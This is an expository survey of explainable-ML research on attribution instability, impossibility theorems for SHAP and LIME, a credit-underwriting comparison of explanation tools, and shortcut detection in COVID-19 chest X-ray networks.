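Other types of model have the same problem. In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026), SHAP ranked the two blood pressure measurements in the Framingham heart data first and second for one member of an ensemble, and at the bottom for some of the others.

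### The impossibility theorem

In May 2026 the same three authors published *The Attribution Impossibility*, which proves that no method can remove this instability without giving something up. The theorem concerns rankings of features by a global importance score, such as the average size of their SHAP values. It uses three definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the higher score in that model.
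- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair of features, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, the procedure can produce one model in which the first scores higher and another in which the second does. To prove the theorem, suppose perimeter scores higher than area in model 1 and lower in model 2. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say perimeter above area. If the ranking is stable, perimeter is also above area for model 2. But a ranking faithful to model 2 has to put area above perimeter, which is a contradiction.

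The argument is valid for any importance score because it doesn't depend on the details of SHAP. The theorem's relevance in practice depends almost entirely on whether its assumption holds, so the important question is when two retrained models actually disagree.

*The Attribution Impossibility* shows that the importance ranking of two correlated features must vary between training runs if the features are interchangeable in the data, the training procedure treats them alike and exact ties never occur. Each order then has a probability of one half. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that always produces the same model from the same data. For example, changing the seed does not affect boosted trees trained without random sampling of rows or columns, although new training data can still change the ranking.

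Rankings become unstable when features are both correlated and similarly important. In 50 models trained on the breast cancer data, the largest perimeter and the largest area had a correlation of 0.98, and their order in the ranking differed in 48% of comparisons between models. Average area and average number of concave points on the nucleus outline had a correlation of 0.82, but their order differed in only 2% of comparisons because one was clearly more important. In 32,581 loans from LendingClub, none of the three correlated pairs changed order.

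### How common unstable rankings are

To find out how often this happens, the authors surveyed 77 public data sets. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each, with different seeds, and compared the SHAP rankings for every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a data set as unstable if at least three of the 20 models (more than 10%) ranked any such pair in its less common order. They found 52 unstable data sets, or 68%.

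Data sets with many features easily meet the criterion for instability, because one swap in rank between two unimportant features is enough. Of the data sets with fewer than 20 features, 35% were unstable, compared with 93% of those with 20 or more. A validator might not care whether a feature ranks 31st or 32nd. Most of the data sets also come from a collection made for comparing algorithms, and they may not resemble the data that banks and hospitals use.

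The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. It gives the chance of detecting a borderline pair as 60% in one place and 32% in another. But using so few models can also cause false alarms. If a pair's less common order occurs in 8% of models, it will appear in at least three out of 20 about one time in five, and a data set with several such pairs has several chances to be wrongly counted. The true figure could therefore be lower or higher than 68%.

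A separate experiment shows that most of the instability in neural networks comes from retraining rather than random sampling within SHAP. On the breast cancer data, 87% of pairs were unstable across 20 retrained networks, but only 11% were unstable when KernelSHAP was rerun 20 times on one network with different background rows. Permutation importance was less stable than SHAP under retraining. For boosted trees, 91% of pairs were unstable with permutation importance and 41% with TreeSHAP.

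### Whether a changed ranking is a fault

One objection to the theorem is that different models should have different explanations. A hospital that installs one fixed model needs an explanation of that model, regardless of what model another seed would have produced.

Validators often approve a training procedure as well as a single fixed model. A bank may retrain its credit model every quarter with the same code and newer data. If the validator approves the procedure because income is the most important feature, that reason may no longer hold after the next run. In a simulated lending system with five correlated income features, 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants had a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 retrained models was used. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which would matter little to a validator but could confuse an applicant who received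 one letter citing salary and another citing bonus.

Both positions are right, but about different questions, and *The Attribution Impossibility* distinguishes explanations of one model from explanations of what a procedure tends to learn. It is less careful about this distinction when it argues that a SHAP audit for discrimination is no better than a coin flip if postcode, a possible stand-in for race, is correlated with an equally important feature. That is true of the procedure before the model is trained. Once the model exists, an audit can establish how much it relies on postcode, and a different result for a second model does not make the first audit wrong.

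### Averaging over retrained models

The most direct way to explain a procedure is to run it many times and average the attributions. Caraker and colleagues propose a method called DASH:

1. Train 200 boosted-tree models with random settings, and let each tree see only 10–50% of the features, so that different models rely on different members of a correlated group.
2. Keep the models that predict nearly as well as the best one.
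3. From these, choose up to 30 that use the features as differently as possible.
4. Calculate SHAP values for each chosen model and average them.

In the linear simulations, retraining 30 times with different seeds gave rankings as stable as DASH's. DASH was more stable on the breast cancer data (0.925 against 0.862) and in simulations with non-linear effects and strong correlations. It took about three times as long as the usual practice of tuning and explaining one model.

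The number of models needed depends on how close the features are. If Δ is the average gap between two features' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that gap between models, getting the order right 95% of the time takes about

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

models. Eleven are enough if the gap is half the standard deviation. For the largest perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, the gap is only about 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula gives about 120 models. With 25 models, the averaged order still changed in 30% of comparisons.

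A more serious problem for validation is that averaging can hide a fault in the model that goes into use. Suppose half of the retrained skin-lesion networks rely on surgical ink and the other half on the lesion's colour. The average gives ink half the credit, whichever network the hospital installs. A validator who sees this average knows that the training procedure is dangerous, but still has to explain the installed network separately. If only one network in 25 relies on ink, the average may not reveal it.

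### Averaging the models instead

Another option is to average the models' predictions and explain the combined model. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) used ensembles to make explanations of neural networks more consistent. If the bank also uses the combined model for its decisions, the explanation describes the model in use, and retraining changes the explanation less. However, every prediction requires running all the models.

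Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, argue that this works better than averaging the explanations. They want to know how much each feature helps to predict the outcome in the population. One of their measures, called LOCO, retrains the model without a feature and records how much the error rises. If the individual models predict badly, their LOCO scores are biased, and averaging biased scores leaves the bias in place. Averaging the predictions first produces a better model and so reduces the bias. For squared error, and apart from sampling noise, they show that

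error of the combined model's score = average error of the separate scores × [r + (1 − r)/B]

where B is the number of models and r is the correlation between their outputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, combining them first nearly halves the error. The advantage was also large for SAGE, which uses the Shapley formula to divide a model's overall accuracy among the features, but small for permutation importance.

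Paillard and colleagues recommend explaining a single ensemble that averages independently trained models. Caraker and colleagues reject this advice because the ensemble they tested was no more stable than an ordinary model (0.956 against 0.958). Their ensemble was one boosted model with 2,000 trees built in sequence, so the experiment doesn't test what Paillard and colleagues recommend.

The disagreement mostly disappears for SHAP values of predictions. If two models give a feature 3 points and 1 point, marginal SHAP with the same background rows gives it 2 points in the average of the two models. *Combination of Weak Learners eXplanations to Improve Random Forest eXplicability Robustness* (2024) makes the same point about the trees in a random forest. The order of averaging and explaining matters only if the analyst takes absolute values before averaging, or measures importance by the model's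 error, as LOCO and SAGE do.

### Ties, groups and conditional values

A validator can also give up completeness and report features as tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* suggests training at least five models, calculating the difference between two features' scores in each, and dividing the average difference by its standard error. If the result is between −1.96 and 1.96, the features count as tied. This takes less computation than training 25 models, but with only five, a tie may just mean there was too little evidence to separate the features. In a simulation, a similar rule, which ranked features only if their confidence intervals did not overlap, left almost half of the correlated pairs unranked.

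Grouping gives a single attribution to a set of correlated features. Cickovic and Serafino suggest groups such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status. In the earlier example, the models 3x₁ + 2x₂ and x₁ + 4x₂ divide the attribution differently between the two features, but if both features are one unit above average, the group's attribution is 5 points in both models. Grouping needs no retraining, but someone has to choose the groups, which can take substantial research when many correlations overlap.

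In *Stabilising Explainability Fragility in Cybersecurity AI*, Vourganas and Michala (2026) use grouped attributions for models that detect attacks on computer networks, and propose penalising unstable attributions during training. The penalty makes the explanations more stable but produces a different model, so the validator has to check the new model's accuracy.

A group attribution does not show which member of the group the model uses. This does little harm for salary and bonus, but if a group called "lesion appearance" included surgical ink, the attribution would hide any reliance on the ink, which is the fault a validator is looking for. Features should share a group only if the validator would be equally content for the model to rely on any of them.

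Conditional SHAP has a similar effect without explicit groups, because it spreads credit among correlated features. Suppose x₁ and x₂ follow a normal distribution and are both one unit above average. Marginal SHAP gives them 3 and 2 points in the first model and 1 and 4 in the second. Conditional SHAP gives each feature between 2.48 and 2.52 points in both models. The order of the features still reverses between the models, so the theorem applies, but the gap is too small to mislead anyone who looks at the values instead of the ranks.

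*The Attribution Impossibility* argues that switching to conditional SHAP does not help when the features have equal effects, which is true of how the features are ranked. Its supporting experiment used the SHAP software's "interventional" mode, which calculates marginal values, so it provides little evidence about how stable conditional values are. The main drawbacks of conditional values are still that they are difficult to estimate with many features and that they give credit to features the model ignores.

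## Which tools identified why 3,000 credit applicants were rejected

Cickovic and Serafino generated their own data, so they could score explanations against a known formula. For real loan applicants, nobody knows the correct explanation of a complex model's prediction. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) compares explanation tools without such a reference. The study was a joint project of Stanford's business school and FinRegLab, a non-profit that researches technology in finance.

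FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) explains that US lenders must tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Regulators discourage giving more than four, so the study had each tool identify four features, or drivers, behind each rejection. A validator could use the same lists to check whether a model rejects people for acceptable reasons.

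### The models and the tools

The data came from a national credit bureau and covered about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The 652 features included measures of missed payments, balances and length of credit history. Blattner and colleagues trained four models on about half of the applicants to predict serious credit card delinquency or bankruptcy within two years.

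| Model | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| Boosted trees | 652 | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

The study calls the models with 44 features simple and those with 652 complex. Applicants counted as rejected if their predicted risk was above 10%. The researchers drew 3,000 at random from those the boosted trees rejected.

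Five companies that sell explanation software named four drivers for each applicant, and the researchers added four open-source tools. The published results do not identify the companies. The nine tools worked in three ways:

- Four used signed SHAP values and named the features that raised the predicted risk most.
- Two used the absolute size of the SHAP values, whether they were positive or negative.
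- Three used LIME, and two of these ranked features by absolute size.

A tool that ranks features by absolute size, ignoring the sign, can give a false reason for a rejection. In the faulty loan model, it would list high debt as the second reason for rejecting an applicant with missed payments and high debt, although high debt has a marginal SHAP value of −11, which means it counted against rejection.

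### Two tests that need no right answer

The neighbour test checks whether the model also rejects similar people:

1. Take a rejected applicant and the four drivers that a tool has named.
2. Find another applicant whose values for those four features are as close as possible.
3. Check whether the model rejects this neighbour too.

If the model accepts the neighbour, something other than the four drivers must have contributed to the rejection. A good tool therefore produces few accepted neighbours. For comparison, the researchers also matched applicants on four randomly chosen features.

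In the perturbation test, the researchers changed the four drivers in a favourable direction, within the range found in the data, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They repeated this with four random features and with the feature most closely correlated with each driver.

A tool can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a tool explains the plain loan model, which ignores debt, and names high debt as the reason for rejecting an applicant with missed payments and high debt. Only 10% of applicants with high debt have no missed payments, so the model accepts only 10% of the possible neighbours, compared with 50% of all applicants. The tool therefore does well on the neighbour test, even though the model does not use debt. It fails the perturbation test because lowering the debt does not change the model's decision. Conditional SHAP differs from marginal SHAP in the same way, since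 a tool can do well on the neighbour test, but not on the perturbation test, by naming a feature that is only correlated with one the model uses.

### Results for the complex models

| Drivers chosen by | Neighbours accepted | Average change in predicted risk | Applicants approved after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed SHAP values | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 | 2% |

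The tools with signed SHAP values beat both the random and the correlated features every time. The LIME tools beat random features in only 56% of the perturbation comparisons, and the changes they indicated would lower the predicted risk slightly raised it on average. The open-source tools did about as well as the commercial ones.

The treatment of signs explains part of the gap between SHAP and LIME. The SHAP tools that ranked by absolute size had 15% to 24% accepted neighbours, much worse than the 4% for signed values. But signs cannot explain the whole gap, because one LIME tool also used signed values and even the best LIME result was 20%.

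Changing the four drivers rarely overturned a rejection. Even the best tool's changes got only 15% of applicants approved, although the model rejected up to about 97% of the neighbours chosen using tools from the same group. Both results can hold because a neighbour with the same four values is a real person who probably resembles the applicant in many correlated features too, while the perturbation test changes only four of the 652 features. Some applicants were also so far above the 10% threshold that a fall of a few points could not get them approved.

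Some companies also supplied their own models, and with those models the changes got between 11% and 38% of applicants approved. The models differed in type and number of features, so the higher figures are not evidence that the companies' explanations were better.

### Why LIME did better on the logistic model

| Drivers chosen by | Neighbours accepted | Average change in predicted risk | Applicants approved after the changes |
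|---|---|---|---|
| Signed SHAP values | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
| LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
| Random choice | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

On the logistic regression, every LIME tool beat random features in both tests, and LIME did better on average than signed SHAP in the perturbation test. Blattner and colleagues suggest that this is because LIME fits a linear model. A logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale, so LIME's approximation suits it much better than boosted trees or a large neural network.

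The number of features may matter as much as linearity. LIME had already failed on Visani and colleagues' model with 100 features, and the complex models here had 652. The logistic regression was both more linear and had far fewer features, so its results can't show how much each factor mattered.

Results also varied widely between tools, which the averages don't show. On the logistic regression, the average fall in predicted risk ranged from 1 to 17 points for signed SHAP and from 4 to 19 points for LIME.

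### How far the tools agreed

Two tools can name different features that carry nearly the same information, such as missed payments over 30 days and over 60 days. Blattner and colleagues therefore counted the drivers that two tools shared before and after grouping the features. One grouping sorted the features into 14 kinds of information, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, and another sorted them into four types of loan product. The table gives the average number of drivers, out of four, that two tools shared.

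| Tools and model | Separate features | 14 kinds of information | 4 product types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed SHAP, logistic | 2.38 | 2.71 | 3.17 |
| Signed SHAP, complex | 1.79 | 2.25 | 3.10 |
| LIME, logistic | 1.14 | 2.64 | 3.60 |
| LIME, complex | 0.31 | 1.51 | 2.41 |

Blattner and colleagues conclude that grouping resolves most of the disagreement among the best tools, but for the complex models this holds only with the four product types. With 14 groups, the signed SHAP tools still disagreed on 1.75 drivers out of four, down from 2.21. The agreement on product types is also less impressive than it looks, because tools choosing at random among four equally common groups would share about two drivers.

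A comparison based on correlations is more convincing because it includes random pairs of features as a benchmark. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average correlation between the drivers that two tools ranked in the same position was 45 for signed SHAP on the complex models and 13 for LIME, compared with 17 for random pairs. When two signed SHAP tools disagreed, they often chose related features, but the features that LIME tools chose were no more related than random pairs.

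Krishna and colleagues studied such conflicts in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which later work cites as evidence that explanation methods often give very different results. Disagreement alone cannot show which method is wrong. The lending study also tested each tool against the model, and the tools that did well agreed with one another more. Agreement is still weak evidence of quality, since tools that use the same SHAP software will share its errors.

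### Limits of the lending study

The researchers had no known right answer to check the tools against, so they could compare them only with one another and with random or correlated features. They could not establish that the four named drivers were the most important ones. Their models had also gone through much less testing and revision than a lender's would. The credit bureau hid the names of some features, so the companies could not make full use of their knowledge of lending or turn the drivers into the broader reasons that applicants receive.

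A more serious limitation for validators is that both tests measure how well a tool explains rejections, not how well it finds faults. In the faulty loan model, everyone with missed payments is rejected. A tool that always named only missed payments would get a perfect score on the neighbour test, but it would never reveal the model's strange treatment of low debt. Blattner and colleagues warn that a short list of drivers can lose information about how a model behaves in unusual situations.

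### A benchmark on 32 data sets

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared LIME and KernelSHAP on a much wider range of data. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees on each of 32 data sets. They also tested feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records how much the prediction changes.

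One of their measures, the faithfulness estimate, runs from −1 to 1 and is high if changing a feature with a large attribution changes the prediction a lot. They averaged it within bands of model accuracy. For cases that all three models classified correctly, the averages ranged from 0.28 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP, from −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME, and from 0.81 to 0.94 for feature ablation.

Pereira and colleagues point out that this measure unfairly favors feature ablation, which calculates its attributions in almost the same way as the measure calculates its scores. The three methods scored nearly the same on another measure, which removes the features in order of importance. LIME was the least faithful method by the first measure, but its explanations generally changed least when the inputs changed slightly.

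The benchmark ranked SHAP above LIME, as the lending study did, but it ran both methods with very little computation. Each explanation used only 200 altered copies, while the standard LIME software uses 5,000 by default, and the data sets had 93 features on average. Pereira and colleagues also suspect that their narrow kernel made LIME perform worse.

### Why the reasons for a rejection are not advice

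An applicant who receives four reasons for a rejection will probably try to improve those four things. To test how well this could work, Blattner and colleagues asked companies for a separate list of changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. They told the companies which features could change in that time and how much those features typically changed.

For the logistic regression, the companies proposed an average of eight changes per applicant, which got 80% of applicants approved. For the boosted trees, an average of 62 changes got 36% approved, and for the larger neural network, an average of 137 changes got 27% approved. The most successful method for that network got 73% approved, but it required an average of 538 changes per applicant, about a third of which were larger than any change in the data.

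For the complex models, a company's list of recommended changes typically included only one of the four drivers it had named for that applicant's rejection. Lists from two different companies had no changes in common for more than 80% of applicants.

A reason for rejection can be correct but useless as advice. A past default may explain a rejection, but the applicant cannot undo it within a year. Other features cannot change separately. Paying off a credit card, for example, alters the current balance, the average balance and the share of the limit in use. If the applicant pays off the card with a personal loan, some features improve and others worsen. To predict the overall effect, a lender has to know how people's behaviour changes their records, and the model does not contain this information.

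Even for a single feature that the applicant can change, an attribution may not show whether raising or lowering it would help. In the faulty loan model, SHAP correctly identifies low debt as a driver for applicants with missed payments and low debt. An applicant who took this as advice would borrow more. Their predicted risk would then fall from 90% to 50%, and the bank would still reject them.

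### One attribution for opposite behaviours

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem with direction is general. Suppose a credit model uses only income. Half of the background applicants earn $20,000 and half earn $60,000. The applicant to explain earns $50,000. Two possible models predict these risks:

| Income | Model A | Model B |
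|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 50% | 10% |
| $50,000 | 40% | 40% |
| $60,000 | 10% | 50% |

The baseline is 30% in both models, so income gets a SHAP value of +10 points in both. But a higher income lowers the risk in model A and raises it in model B. Someone who sees only the prediction and the SHAP value cannot tell which model the bank uses.

The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness, called local accuracy in SHAP, means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, but the theorem does not cover LIME.

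Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions:

- Some of the background data lie outside the small range around the input that the user wants to know about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way inside that range and follow simple bent lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, any behaviour near the input can occur together with any attribution. The proof adjusts the model's outputs far from the input until the attribution has the desired value, as the outputs at $20,000 and $60,000 do in the example. A rule that uses the attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", therefore satisfies

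sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity and specificity are the rule's success rates on the least favourable model of each kind. Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1.

Because a worst case may not be typical, Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the sign of the attribution differed from the direction of the curve across a simple family of curves with random coefficients. It differed in 25% to 50% of cases. They then trained neural networks on eight standard data sets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and the model's slope did better on simple tabular data, but no method worked well on images.

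The lending study, where SHAP did much better than LIME, used a different task, so the two results may not conflict. In its perturbation test, the tools only had to choose four features out of hundreds, and the researchers decided which way to change them. Bilodeau and colleagues used the attribution to determine the direction. SHAP may be good at finding features that matter to a rejection but poor at predicting the effect of a small change in one of them.

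The theorem is a smaller problem for validators than for applicants, because validators can run the model. One extra prediction at an income of $60,000 distinguishes model A from model B. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then querying the model repeatedly to answer it.

### When an explanation rules something out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study what someone can learn from an explanation if they otherwise know only the prediction and the type of model that produced it. Many models of that type could have made the same prediction. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that those models could otherwise have produced on a random sample of other inputs.

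Consider an explanation that gives the model's slope at the input. If the model is a straight line, the prediction and the slope determine it completely, so the explanation is as informative as possible. Now suppose the model may have tiny ripples, for example

f(x) = 2x + 0.001 × sin(10,000x)

The ripples never change the output by more than 0.001, but the slope varies between −8 and 12, so you can't infer predictions elsewhere from the slope at one point.

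Marginal SHAP values are uninformative if the decision tree can be arbitrarily deep, and informative if its depth has a known limit. The proof assumes continuous features and exact SHAP values. An applicant's SHAP values then depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as the same income to the cent. A random sample of other people will almost never include such a match. A deep enough tree can give each of these people their own tiny leaf with any prediction, without changing the applicant's SHAP values. A tree with limited depth has too few leaves to do this for a large enough sample.

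Correlated features can make SHAP uninformative even for simple models. If two features are always equal in the data, marginal SHAP still uses the model's outputs for inputs where they differ. Günther and colleagues show that for simple step functions with a known average, adjusting these outputs can keep the SHAP values the same whatever the model predicts on the real data.

An explanation counts as informative if it rules out even one pattern of predictions. This is a very weak requirement, so limiting tree depth may not help much in practice. Lundberg and colleagues' hospital model added up 530 trees with a maximum depth of 10, which could correspond to a single tree with thousands of levels. However, the theorem for deep trees allows models that no sensible training procedure would produce. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations may not be a big problem for exploring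 data or debugging code. They are more concerned about legal and safety-critical uses, where people expect to be able to rely on the explanations.

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) treats explanations as statistics of a function. A mean, for example, correctly summarises a set of numbers even though very different sets can have the same mean. A reader who wants to know the spread needs a separate statistic.

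### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues (2026) propose supplying the missing information on an explanation card. The card accompanies an ordinary explanation and states in plain language which conclusions are valid for the model. The organisation providing the explanation has to identify these conclusions, because it can query the model and the recipient usually cannot.

In one example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000, and suggests increasing the balance to $14,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, meaning a similar input that would get a different decision. The applicant plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. The plan assumes that the advice will still hold for someone two years older, and that saving more than $14,000 would not hurt the application. Either assumption can be false with a complicated model.

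Günther and colleagues made a card for a decision tree trained on German credit data. According to the card, the applicant should open a savings account and deposit 100 marks. The card also states that this advice holds for any larger deposit, provided the applicant does not open a checking account, and that other changes, such as a new job, could alter the decision.

Their card for SHAP is intended for a doctor who wants to understand a model that predicts heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, it is made as follows:

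1. Find the 50 most similar patients.
2. Plot their SHAP values for age against their ages.
3. For each of these patients, change only the age and record how the model's prediction changes.
4. Draw two lines around the plot to mark the largest and smallest changes.

If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the plot as the approximate effect of age on the prediction for similar patients. If they are far apart, the card includes a warning against that reading. In one example, the SHAP values for age rose among similar patients, but increasing the patient's age lowered the prediction. The SHAP values of other features had changed along with age, and a plot for age alone could not show this.

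Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values become informative when they come with a sufficiently tight guarantee that they stay nearly constant throughout a region containing some of the population. For some models, no useful guarantee exists.

Much of the SHAP card's value comes from step 3, which uses individual conditional expectation curves. A validator can draw these curves without calculating SHAP values, although SHAP may help decide which of several hundred features to examine. The card could prevent mistakes by applicants and doctors, who cannot run the model, but Günther and colleagues leave testing this to future user studies.

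## Chest X-ray models that relied on shortcuts

In 2020, several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington suspected that such networks had learned something other than the disease. They investigated this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a 2020 preprint that appeared in a journal in 2021. Any shortcuts they found would be accidental, unlike the snow in the husky experiment.

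The research groups had mostly published instructions for building their networks, not the trained networks. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the Washington team therefore trained a representative network and hundreds of variants. The team's results come from these reconstructions. One of the published models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reports that it is unclear whether the hospitals used it on patients or only for research.

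### Where the training images came from

The team put together two data sets. The first copied the recipe of the published models, and the second was meant to be fairer.

| | X-rays without COVID-19 | X-rays with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First data set | 112,120 from one US hospital | 408 from journal figures and websites |
| Second data set | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia, Spain | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region |

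These counts are for the full collections, before the team removed unsuitable images. In the first data set, any consistent difference between the two sources perfectly predicted the label, so a network could score well just by recognising images from the US hospital.

Networks trained on the first data set did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on the second data set. Performance was measured by AUC, so "half" presumably refers to the part above 0.5. The team expected training on the second data set to work better, because all its images came from one region. But networks trained on it also did well on their own held-out images and badly on the other data set.

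DeGrave and colleagues checked other possible reasons for the drop. Using simpler models, including a logistic regression, did not reduce it. The drop also remained when the team counted only X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They ran this check because X-rays in journals might show more obvious disease than ordinary hospital X-rays of patients who tested positive.

The researchers first suspected a fault because of the data sources, and the test on outside images then exposed it. They used explanation methods afterwards to find out which cues the networks relied on.

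### What the heat maps and generated images added

A heat map, or saliency map, colours each pixel of an image by its attribution. In some X-rays, the maps highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. They also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters that identify the left or right side of the body, which had different styles in the two sources. Other maps highlighted the edges and corners of the image, the diaphragm, or arrows that appeared only in the collection from journals and websites.

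The second method used two generative networks, which produce images. One learned to make X-rays of patients without COVID-19 resemble those of patients with it, and the other learned the reverse. Training required that an image passed through both networks come back nearly unchanged, which discouraged needless alterations. The networks made lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also changed markers and borders.

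A heat map can only show where a marker is, but a generated image shows how the marker would have to change. The generative networks learned what distinguishes the two collections of images, though, and a classifier might not use all of those differences. The classifiers reliably predicted the new class when the team gave them the altered images, so they must have relied on something the generative networks had changed. This test could not show whether that was the lungs or the markers.

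To test the markers separately, the team swapped them between the X-rays of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. In the reported example, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first patient and rose by a factor of about a million for the second. For comparison, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the first patient's odds as much, and only four raised the second patient's odds more. The shoulders were usually in the top corners of the COVID-19-positive images, and moving them there in an X-ray from a patient without COVID-19 raised the predicted odds by a factor of about 700.

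The team also found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, in images from other hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 in both the training images and the outside images, it could be a shortcut that an outside test does not reveal. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. The loss of half that performance supports this, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts.

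### How SHAP-style attribution works on pixels

An X-ray reduced to 320 × 320 pixels still has 102,400 features, far too many for anyone to calculate a neural network's exact Shapley values by going through the coalitions. One solution is to treat larger patches as the features, as LIME does. DeGrave and colleagues instead used expected gradients, a method from Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. It works as follows:

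1. Pick a random reference image from a background set.
2. Blend it with the X-ray in a random proportion.
3. Calculate the slope of the network's output for every pixel of the blend, meaning how fast the output changes as that pixel gets brighter.
4. Multiply each slope by the difference between the pixel's value in the X-ray and in the reference.
5. Repeat with other references and proportions, and average the results.

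In symbols, the attribution of pixel i is

φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × [slope of f for pixel i at x′ + α(x − x′)]

where x is the X-ray, x′ is a random reference and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The method is practical because a neural network's slopes for all the pixels can come from a single backward calculation.

Like marginal SHAP, expected gradients satisfies local accuracy and assigns zero to a pixel that never affects the output. The two methods can still disagree, because Shapley values add pixels one at a time while expected gradients changes them all together. If the output is x₁² × x₂ and both pixels go from 0 to 1, the Shapley values are ½ and ½, but expected gradients gives ⅔ and ⅓.

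The older integrated gradients method uses one reference, often a completely black image. With a black reference, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for any black pixel in the X-ray, however much the network relies on that pixel. Averaging over many references avoids this problem. For the COVID-19 networks, the references were training images without the disease. The maps looked similar when the team took references from the other data set.

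### Why neighbouring pixels are an extreme case of correlation

Adjacent pixels in an X-ray usually have almost the same brightness, so a network can get the same information from any of them. Suppose a marker covers 100 pixels that are all black in the reference and all white in the X-ray. One network responds to the average brightness of the marker, and another responds only to a single pixel in it. If the marker raises the output by 5 points in both networks, expected gradients assigns 0.05 points to each pixel in the first network and all 5 points to one pixel in the second.

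Both maps are faithful, and the two networks make identical predictions as long as the marker is all black or all white. But a validator would see a faint patch on one map and a tiny dot on the other. The attributions over the whole marker sum to 5 in both cases, so it is safer to compare regions than individual pixels.

Correlation also makes the blended images unrealistic. A blend of two patients' X-rays has two faint rib cages and perhaps two overlapping markers. Expected gradients measures the network's gradients on these blends, which are unlike anything in the training data. Partial dependence plots and marginal SHAP have the same weakness on tabular data.

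Erion and colleagues use the correlation between pixels during training. They assume that neighbouring pixels should have a similar effect on the output, and penalise the network if the pixels' attributions differ. On a standard collection of small photographs, this produced smoother maps and a network that performed better on noisy images, but accuracy fell from 93% to 85%. A weaker penalty reduced accuracy less and gave a smaller benefit. The smoother maps describe a different network, so a validator could not use this method to explain one that is already trained.

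### Where a model looks and what it uses there

A heat map marks a region of an image, which can contain several cues. If it highlights a laterality marker, the network might be using the letter's shape, its brightness or its distance from the edge. *xAI-CV*, a survey of explanation methods for images (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), makes the same point about pictures of birds, where a highlighted region does not show whether the network has learned "beak" or just "bright area".

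The ambiguity is more serious when the map highlights the right place. A bright patch over the lungs could mean that the network has detected pneumonia or the contrast settings of one hospital's scanner. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux report that a network's heat maps matched the areas radiologists considered important, but they still found signs of bias from the data sources.

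*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found such cues in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays. Images with and without the disease differed in sharpness and contrast. These are properties of the whole image, so highlighting a spot could not identify them.

### Randomising the network's weights

A heat map can also look sensible without depending on what the network has learned. For example, a method that mostly traces outlines would highlight the ribs whatever the network had learned. Julius Adebayo and others proposed two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

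The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. The tester can randomise all the weights at once, work through the layers cumulatively, or randomise one layer at a time, and then compares the new map with the original. If the map hardly changes, it can't help find a fault in what the network learned. The second test trains another network on the same images with shuffled labels and checks whether its maps differ from those of the network trained on the original labels.

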